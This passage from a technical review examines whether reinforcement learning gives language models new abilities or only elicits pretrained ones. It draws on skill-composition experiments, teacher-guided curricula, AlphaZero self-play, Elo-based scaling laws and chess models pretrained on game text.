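Supporters of the open-ended reading often argue that new skills come from combining old ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* using functions that transform strings of text, where a skill means predicting what a function does to a given string. They found that a model that already knew individual functions could learn through reinforcement learning to apply one to the output of another, and they count this as a new skill. Because the task is artificial, the model could not rely on memorised answers.

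*Select and Improve* reports a result that seems to conflict with this. Models learned to solve single arithmetic problems, then trained with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five, where each problem uses the previous answer. This training greatly improved models that had already seen worked chains of two problems, but did nothing for models that had seen only single problems, although they could solve each problem in a chain on its own.

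The number of successful groups may explain these results. Training can make a model chain two skills more often if it already does so occasionally without prompting, but there is almost nothing to reward if it almost never does. Yuan and colleagues' models may have chained skills often enough for training to reinforce, while the models in *Select and Improve* may have done so only after seeing examples. Nobody has tested this by measuring how often each base model combined skills before training.

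Practice on combinations also helps with longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two mathematics problems so that the second needs the answer to the first. Accuracy on test chains of three was much higher after training with these pairs than after ordinary reinforcement learning:

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary training | Training with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
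| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

The models gained accuracy on problems they could already solve fairly often. This shows improved reliability on longer chains, which is consistent with either reading.

Training a model on separate skills is a less dependable way to teach it to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on the separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) likewise found only limited gains on problems that required two mathematical skills after training models on each skill separately.

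DELTA reports a more favourable result for programming. After training on separate types of bouncing-ball simulation, such as those with a rotating container or added gravity, the model passed every test on 60% to 70% of problems that combined two types, compared with almost none before training. DELTA suggests that code is easier to combine because a program can include both pieces, whereas a mathematical problem may need a new idea to connect the two methods.

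Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, examined the structure of solutions to Countdown, a task in which models combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that reaches a target. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and used arrangements of operations that had not appeared in training. They learned expressions that split the calculation evenly before those that nest one step inside another, and some nested forms remained unreliable.

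Combining skills greatly enlarges what a model could learn from a fixed stock of them. Fifty skills make 2,500 ordered pairs and 125,000 ordered triples, counting repeats. Reinforcement learning could therefore keep finding useful combinations, and the scaling curve could keep rising, for a long time even if the model never learned a new basic skill. Whether this counts as open-ended improvement depends partly on how the term is defined.

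Problems that need a different kind of solution have proved much harder. In DELTA, performance stayed near zero on simulations with special starting conditions that make the ball repeat its path exactly. In OMEGA, problems that called for an unconventional strategy showed little or no improvement. If reinforcement learning could readily invent new methods, gains should have appeared in these tests. But both studies used fairly small models and short training, so their results don't rule out gains from much more compute.

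### Curriculum training with a teacher

A more direct way to make zero-success problems trainable is to show the model how to solve a few of them. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this with five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They first had each model attempt every training problem 256 times to find which ones it solved easily, rarely or not at all. They then trained it to imitate structured solutions, written by a stronger model, to between 20 and 43 problems near or beyond the limit of what it could solve. Finally, they trained it with GRPO on problems matched to its current level. They repeated this cycle three times.

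The tests covered MATH500 and two years of the AIME, 560 problems in all. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, but fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning. Before training, in 538 cases a model failed all 256 attempts at a problem. The trained models solved 226 of these, but failed 38 problems that their base models had solved.

Some of the 226 gains would have appeared without any training. A problem with a true success rate of 0.5% produces no success in 256 attempts about 28% of the time, and a second batch of 256 would probably include one. But the imbalance between 226 gains and 38 losses is too large for chance alone to explain.

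A bigger worry is that one of the five base models, which had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, solved only 16.7% of the 2024 AIME and 10% of the 2025 AIME within 256 attempts. Random guessing would be expected to solve about 23%. The model must often have repeated itself or failed to give a usable answer, perhaps because a length cap cut it off. If so, part of the improvement may come from learning to finish an answer. One model's MATH500 accuracy after training is also reported as 63.9% in one table and 46.1% in another, so the pass@256 scores are the better guide.

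The experiment can't show whether the gain came from reinforcement learning or from the teacher, because it has no run in which the models imitated the teacher's solutions without the reinforcement learning that followed. The ordinary reinforcement learning runs don't isolate the teacher's effect either, since they lacked both the teacher and the careful choice of problems. The teacher probably widened the range of problems the models could solve, since imitation alone widened coverage in Yang's experiment and ordinary reinforcement learning did not do so here on average. Reinforcement learning then probably made the new successes more frequent, which also raises pass@256. If the success rate on a problem rises from 0.3% to 3%, the chance of solving it within 256 attempts rises from 54% to near certainty.

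Each model saw only 60 to 103 teacher solutions over the three rounds, too few to teach much mathematics. The teacher's instructions called for a check midway, an alternative approach and a final review, so the models may mainly have picked up habits that helped them use what they already knew. Even the teacher's contribution could therefore be partly elicitation. The result is good evidence that limited outside help can lead models to solve problems they had always failed, but weak evidence that reinforcement learning would do so on its own.

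A model can also generate its own help. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) trains a model on its own written reviews of its failed attempts. On two software tasks that the model had failed 64 times each, its success rate rose to 1.75% and 3.29%. But a model with a success rate as high as 4.6% could plausibly fail 64 times in a row, so the model may already have had these success rates before this training.

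### Delayed jumps and early plateaus

Delayed learning makes it hard to forecast from the early part of a scaling curve. Sun and colleagues used 16 Nvidia H100s for about three days per 1,000 steps, so the 450 flat steps on HAS took roughly 520 GPU-hours. An S-curve fitted at that point would probably have put the ceiling near 1%, but the model went on to reach almost 100%.

The growth equation that Cheng and colleagues derived for pure reweighting produces a jump of the same shape, so the jump alone does not show that the model discovered something. Under that equation, the probability of choosing a working strategy takes about 1,000 units of compute to rise from 0.1% to 10%, and only about 27 more to rise from 10% to 90%. Nearly the whole run looks flat on a plot of accuracy. Plotting the success rate on a logarithmic axis would show whether it had been growing all along.

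A broad benchmark can hide sudden jumps in individual skills. If a model learns many skills, each after a different delay, the average score rises smoothly, and a plateau may mean only that the next set of skills has not yet taken off. Khatri and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model levelled off as predicted when they doubled its compute from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. But if skills that are ten times rarer need about ten times as much training, doubling the compute is not enough to test for them. The plateau may therefore not be final, but this is no reason to expect a later jump, and the fixed training set remains a plausible cause.

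Mixed training sets also delay jumps because each problem gets fewer attempts. During the flat stretch on HAS, the model made about 470 attempts at each training problem, compared with about 26 per question in all of R1-Zero's training. Sun and colleagues recommend separately tracking the problems that the base model never solves, since averages over a mixed set hide them.

In chess experiments, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, also could not reliably identify the ceiling of an S-curve without runs long enough to level off, and most of their runs were too short. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. A move at just under 5% was already within the model's reach, since 16 attempts would find it at least once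 more than half the time.

A flat curve can also stay flat, as it did on PREPEND. While the success rate is near zero, a developer can't use it alone to tell the two cases apart, but can check whether partial scores are still rising and count how many groups contain a success. If partial scores have stalled and no group contains a success, more of the same training is unlikely to help.

Frontier models' solutions to open mathematical problems don't settle whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities. Pretraining could not have supplied a published solution, since none existed, but an open problem can be solved by a long chain of familiar steps, and reinforcement learning may only have made each step more reliable. A fair comparison would also give the base model the same help as the successful system, which may have made many attempts, used tools or worked with a program that checked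 its proofs. Without that comparison, nobody can say whether the base model would succeed once in a thousand attempts or far too rarely to matter. Even if it failed many times in a row, reinforcement learning might have either taught a new idea or joined old ones together. To find out which, researchers would also have to test the base model on the separate steps of the solution.

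## Games, where the starting point is known

Nobody knows exactly what pretraining put into a language model, so sceptics can almost always credit its gains from reinforcement learning to pretraining. Programs that learn games from random play avoid this problem. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with random parameters and only the rules of chess, shogi and Go, so its network held no knowledge of good play for training to draw out.

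Calling the result a reweighting of random play would not explain it. If winning required choosing the one right move out of 30, 40 times in a game, random play would win about once in 10^59 games.

### From random moves to superhuman play

AlphaZero's method comes from AlphaGo Zero, a program that played only Go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a neural network that takes a position and returns a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of who will win, v. Before each move, the program uses the network to guide a search through 1,600 simulated continuations. The share of the simulations that goes to each move gives a second set of probabilities, π, which usually favours stronger moves than p does. After the game, training adjusts the network to reduce

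loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + a small penalty on large parameters

where z is the result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The first term improves the network's judgement of positions, and the second pulls its move probabilities towards those of the search. If the network gives a move 5% and the search spends 40% of its simulations on it, training pushes the move's probability up towards 40%.

This signal is richer than the one in RLVR. Each move has its own target, whereas GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit. Every game of Go also has a winner, so even two random players produce a result to learn from. Because the program plays against itself, its opponent is always about as strong as it is, so it wins about half its games, the rate at which a win-or-lose reward carries the most information.

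AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly. After three hours of training it played like a human beginner, greedily capturing stones. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months, and earlier versions of AlphaGo began by learning from thousands of human games (DeepMind, 2017).

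The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. It played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard human corner sequences and later preferred variations that professionals had not known. It learned to read ladders only late in training, although human beginners meet this capturing pattern early.

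AlphaZero applied the same approach to three games without tuning it for each. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained a separate network on each game for 700,000 steps.

| Game | Program overtaken during training | When | Final 100-game match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | step 300,000 (4 hours) | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
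| Shogi | Elmo | step 110,000 (under 2 hours) | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee | step 165,000 (8 hours) | 60 wins, 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero after three days' training |

The hours are short because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated the games.

These results establish that reinforcement learning can create abilities from nothing, but not that a human starting point holds a program back. AlphaGo Master used much the same method as AlphaGo Zero but drew on human games and hand-designed inputs, and it beat leading professionals 60–0. After 40 days of training, a larger AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 against Master's 4,858, and it won their match 89–11. On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Learning from people may have weakened Master, although the two programs also differed in their inputs. DeepSeek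 left human solutions out of R1-Zero's training because it worried they would confine the model to human skill, but learning from people did not confine Master in that way.

### Strength against compute

Elo ratings make it possible to plot strength against compute. If one player leads another by d points, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Jones's experiments used Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. An existing program plays Hex perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and Jones set its rating at zero, which makes zero the highest possible rating. The trained programs start at random play, far below zero, and improve from there.

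Each training run followed an S-curve against the logarithm of compute, and small networks levelled off well short of perfect play. The best programs at each level of compute formed a much straighter line, which rose by about 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute and levelled off at zero. A long straight line can therefore emerge from runs that each flatten, which may also have happened between OpenAI's o1 and o3.

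The programs plateau at zero because there is nothing left to learn. On a board one row and column larger, they improved at the same rate per tenfold increase in compute, but needed about seven times as much compute to reach perfect play. From 3×3 to 9×9, that is a factor of about 118,000. A language model that levels off on a fixed set of problems may likewise have learned all there is to learn from them. But small networks levelled off early on boards that larger ones mastered, so a plateau below a perfect score could also be due to the model's size.

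Jones also noticed that doubling a program's compute lets it win about two games in three, which matches a very simple model. In the model, each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two times in three. With ten times as many, it wins 91% of games, compared with 95% at the slope Jones measured. He treats the match as a possible coincidence. If it is more than that, strength could rise steadily just from drawing more strategies from one fixed pool, much like best-of-many sampling. The random start rules out elicitation in Hex, but the straight line does not show that each discovery made the next one possible.

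Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same pattern as in Hex for AlphaZero programs that played Connect Four and Pentago. For Connect Four, they checked the ratings against programs built on a perfect solver and got almost the same slope. An Elo rating is a logarithm of playing strength, so a straight line in Elo is a power law in strength, as *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes in its summary of both studies.

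### Scores that rise unevenly

Most tasks have no opponent to rate a program against, only a score, and scores can rise unevenly for reasons that have little to do with learning. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) give the example of StarPilot, a shooting game that awards one point per enemy destroyed and ten for finishing the level. A program needs some skill at aiming and dodging to reach 5 or 10 points, but not much more to reach 15 or 20, so the program's learning curve has a steep stretch that reflects the scoring rules.

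Their remedy is to replace the score with "intrinsic performance", the least compute with which a model of any size in the same family reaches that score. If the cheapest way to score 10 takes 100 units of compute and the cheapest way to score 20 takes 130, the second program's intrinsic performance is only 30% higher, although it scores twice as much. Measured this way, performance followed a smooth law in six video-game settings, a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2 and a digit-recognition task:

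I^(−β) = (Nc / N)^a + (Ec / E)^b

Here I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters, E is the amount of experience, and the other letters are constants. With unlimited experience the last term vanishes, so each network size has its own performance ceiling. Based on the fitted constants, doubling the network would raise that ceiling about 2.5-fold in Dota 2 and roughly three- to sixfold in the video games. A model that has stopped improving may therefore need more parameters, even when the task still leaves much room for improvement.

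Intrinsic performance cannot forecast scores, however. By definition, the best program at each level of compute has an intrinsic performance equal to that compute, whatever it scores, so the line through the best programs is always straight. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, a Google DeepMind paper from October, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) use a version of Elo instead. They ran every trained program on the same 1,024 game instances and counted each instance as a win for whichever of two programs scored higher on it. They computed ratings from all the pairings, with random play set at zero.

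They tested this on StarPilot and on Craftax, a harder game of exploration and combat. Between 10^15 and 10^17 arithmetic operations, the best program's rating rose by about 241 points in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax with each tenfold increase in compute. Straight lines fitted to these ratings closely predicted the results at 10^18 operations, but lines fitted to the raw scores predicted poorly, especially in Craftax.

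The largest runs used 10^19 operations, about 1/60,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning. In Craftax the program scored 54.0%, compared with 20.6% for the best earlier published result. It also played 135 billion frames to the earlier program's 4 billion, so part of the gain came from the extra experience. The line for each game predicted a final rating about 80 points too high.

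| | Rating at 10^18, recommended model size | Rating at 10^19 | Gain | Gain the line predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1,102.6 | 1,312.3 | 210 | 241 |
| Craftax | 2,062.8 | 2,185.9 | 123 | 224 |

In Craftax, the last tenfold increase in compute produced little more than half the expected gain. Zheng and colleagues did not search for the best settings at 10^19 operations, so the shortfall may come from poorly chosen settings, or the curve may be starting to bend. In their test, the line forecast results well one order of magnitude ahead and less well two ahead, which is still better than forecasts from most language-model curves.

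Craftax also shows that shrinking variety and lost abilities, supposedly a sign of elicitation, can accompany real learning, even in a program that never had any pretraining. Programs first learned to fight enemies and then to enter a dungeon, which earned more reward. While they learned the second skill, they stopped using the first. For a time a smaller network beat a larger one, perhaps because it could drop one skill for the other and needed no extra capacity.

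### A rating without a ceiling

A steady climb in Elo and a flattening pass rate can describe the same improvement. If a program gains s Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, its win rate against an opponent that never changes is

win rate = 1 / (1 + (C₀ / C)^(s/400))

where C is the program's compute and C₀ is the compute at which the two are level. This is the log-sigmoid law that Khatri and colleagues fitted to language models, with a starting score of zero, a ceiling of 100% and a steepness, B, of s/400.

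| Compute relative to the level point | Elo lead at 224 points per tenfold increase | Win rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | |
| 10 | 224 | 78% | 28 points |
| 100 | 448 | 93% | 15 |
| 1,000 | 672 | 98% | 5 |

A benchmark is like a set of opponents that never improve, so its pass rate must eventually flatten even if the model gets stronger at a constant rate. This doesn't fully explain why Khatri and colleagues' runs levelled off near 65%. A model that kept getting stronger on every problem would approach 100%, so theirs must have stopped improving, or nearly stopped, on about a third of them.

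The conversion also works in reverse. The log-sigmoid curve through the two ends of OpenAI's chart of o1 and o3 has a B of about 0.33, which corresponds to about 130 Elo points per tenfold increase in RL compute. That is well below the slopes in the games, but the comparison is loose, because an exam whose problems vary widely in difficulty gives a shallower curve than a single opponent would.

Elo ratings can also distort progress, because a rating depends on who else is in the pool and doesn't reflect the size of each win. A Craftax program that scored one point more than its rival on every instance would earn an enormous Elo lead, although it had barely improved. Draws can instead hide improvement. Silver and colleagues note that they compress the scale in top-level chess, so a program nearing perfect play could appear to have stopped learning because it drew most of its games.

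### Chess models trained like language models

Self-play from random moves involves no pretraining, but the dispute over language models is about pretraining. Shen and colleagues studied it under controlled conditions by pretraining small language models on human chess games written as text, with four tokens to a move and a vocabulary of only 81 tokens. They knew everything in the training data, and they had removed every game that contained a position from the puzzles they used later.

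The models ranged from 5 million to 1 billion parameters. After pretraining, each learned to write out several possible lines of play before choosing one. The researchers then used GRPO to train models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, on chess puzzles, giving a reward of 1 only if every move matched the solution. They started from versions with different amounts of pretraining, which made 36 combinations of size and pretraining, and trained each for 1,000 to 5,000 steps.

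Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 in models of every size, and pass@1 kept rising with more compute. Pass@16 jumped early in the smallest models and then rose slowly. In the larger models it stayed almost flat and sometimes fell slightly, and more pretraining usually improved it more than more reinforcement learning did. This favours the elicitation reading for the larger models, which learned to solve regularly the puzzles they had solved only occasionally, but gained few new ones. The same pattern is behind the dispute over crossing pass@k curves, and here it appears in models whose pretraining data are fully known.

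The results for the 20-million-parameter models look more like open-ended improvement, though reweighting what pretraining put there can also raise pass@16 when many success rates start just below one in 16.

### What pretraining does to the curve

Most of the runs were too short to level off, so Shen and colleagues fitted straight lines to pass@1 against the logarithm of RL compute:

pass@1 = R_ref + S × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

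R_ref is the score at a chosen reference compute, C_ref, and S is the gain in score per tenfold increase in compute. Lower pretraining loss, which means the model predicts human moves better, went with a higher R_ref. The rank correlation was −0.93 at a reference of 10^16 operations and −0.99 at 10^20. Pretraining loss was less closely correlated with the score before reinforcement learning, so the relationship between pretraining quality and score grew stronger with more reinforcement learning.

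The gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute grew with the amount of pretraining data. On puzzles of medium difficulty, it rose by 1.6 to 1.9 points with ten times more pretraining data, and by 0.4 to 1.4 points with a model ten times larger. When the researchers left out one run at a time and predicted it from the others, the typical error was about two points. The error rose to about five points when they left out every run of the largest model size, so forecasts for bigger models are less reliable.

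Only the 20-million-parameter runs went far enough for the researchers to fit a ceiling. Across ten of these runs, which differed only in the amount of pretraining, the fitted ceiling ranged from 12% to 47% and rose steadily as pretraining loss fell. This is the most direct evidence so far that pretraining influences where reinforcement learning levels off, and it favours the view that reinforcement learning draws out what pretraining put there. It isn't proof, because a model with more pretraining may also be better at learning new things, which would raise its ceiling too.

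The steeper slopes may be the same finding in another form. On an S-curve of a given steepness, the gain per tenfold increase at the midpoint is proportional to the distance between the starting score and the ceiling. If more pretraining raises the ceiling more than the starting score, it also steepens the middle of the curve.

Shen and colleagues then calculated how best to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. When the budget is small, nearly all of it should go to pretraining, because reinforcement learning achieves little from a weak start. The best share for reinforcement learning rises as the budget grows. For the 20-million-parameter model, it rose from 5% to 32%. In the fitted law, it rose from about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model is best to about 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model is best. Scores hardly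 change near the best split, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the upward trend held when the researchers allowed for this.

Pretraining's diminishing returns would explain a rising share of compute for reinforcement learning just as well as open-ended improvement would. The share reflects where additional compute raises accuracy most, and accuracy can rise through elicitation alone. The researchers also warn that their straight lines hold only over the range they measured and are not evidence of unbounded improvement.

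### What happened to individual moves

Chess can be studied more closely than mathematics because every position has a short list of legal moves. Shen and colleagues estimated the model's probability for each legal move before and after reinforcement learning by averaging over 128 samples of its written reasoning.

They first tested whether training had simply sharpened the old preferences, that is, raised every probability to the same power α and rescaled. For a 50-million-parameter model, the best single α grew from 1.05 after 50 steps to 1.35 after 750, but this sharpening accounted for only about 17% of the difference between the old and new probabilities. The best α also varied widely from position to position. The simplest version of the elicitation reading, in which the model just becomes more confident, fails here. Training could still have reweighted the old probabilities to favour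 correct moves by different amounts in different positions.

On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already ranked among its top three. As the puzzles got harder, training more often promoted rare correct moves, but it also more often strengthened wrong ones. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave a wrong move a probability of about 95% and the right move almost none. Learning to write out lines of play spread the probability over many moves. Reinforcement learning then made the right move the model's first choice, although another wrong move kept a considerable share.

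A move with a 4% probability is easy to find by sampling, but a puzzle may need several such moves in a row. If it needs three, the model solves it about once in 16,000 attempts. If training raises the probability of each move to 50%, the success rate rises to 12.5%, and pass@16 rises from about 0.1% to 88%. Discoveries of this kind should have raised pass@16. It stayed flat in the larger models, which suggests that there were too few such discoveries, or that training also strengthened mistakes and the model lost about as many puzzles as it gained.

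The model's choice of moves narrowed much more than its wording did. Entropy over moves fell from 1.37 to 0.71, roughly from four equally likely moves to two, while entropy per token of the written reasoning fell only from 0.54 to 0.49. The model considered more candidate moves, and better ones as judged by the chess engine Stockfish, but it looked no further ahead and still struggled with lines of more than five moves. It seems to have made better use of a familiar habit without gaining a new skill such as deeper calculation.

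### A check in mathematics

To test whether the results carry over to ordinary language, Shen and colleagues pretrained a model with about 1 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. They saved 14 versions, starting at 10 billion tokens, taught each to imitate worked solutions, and then trained it with GRPO on 24,900 mathematics problems.

The versions with more pretraining again reached higher accuracy at equal RL compute and improved faster, with a slope that grew almost in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. This makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to chess. But the check covers one model size and includes only pass@1 results, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning widened the range of problems the model could solve.

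### Fixed puzzles and improving opponents

Reinforcement learning improved AlphaZero's chess far more than it improved the chess models' play. Several differences could explain this. The chess models trained on 62,300 puzzles, using 256 per step for 1,000 to 5,000 steps, so they went through the set between four and 20 times. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million new games in its first three days. Puzzles also stop providing a training signal once the model masters them, whereas a self-play opponent improves along with the program.

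The chess models also lacked AlphaZero's search during training. During self-play, that search finds moves that the network rates too low, and the network learns from them. A chess model could learn only from lines it wrote itself, scored by whether the final answer matched one fixed solution.

The third difference is the human prior, which gave the chess models a head start but also strong wrong preferences, such as the 95% favourite, that training sometimes reinforced. Reinforcement learning took AlphaGo Master, which had learned from human games, far beyond human play, so the prior alone is unlikely to explain the flat pass@16. Shen and colleagues did not train any models by self-play, which would have helped to separate the causes.

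Most language-model training resembles the puzzles more than the games. A mathematics problem does not become harder when the model improves, so developers have to keep finding new problems that the model solves only some of the time.
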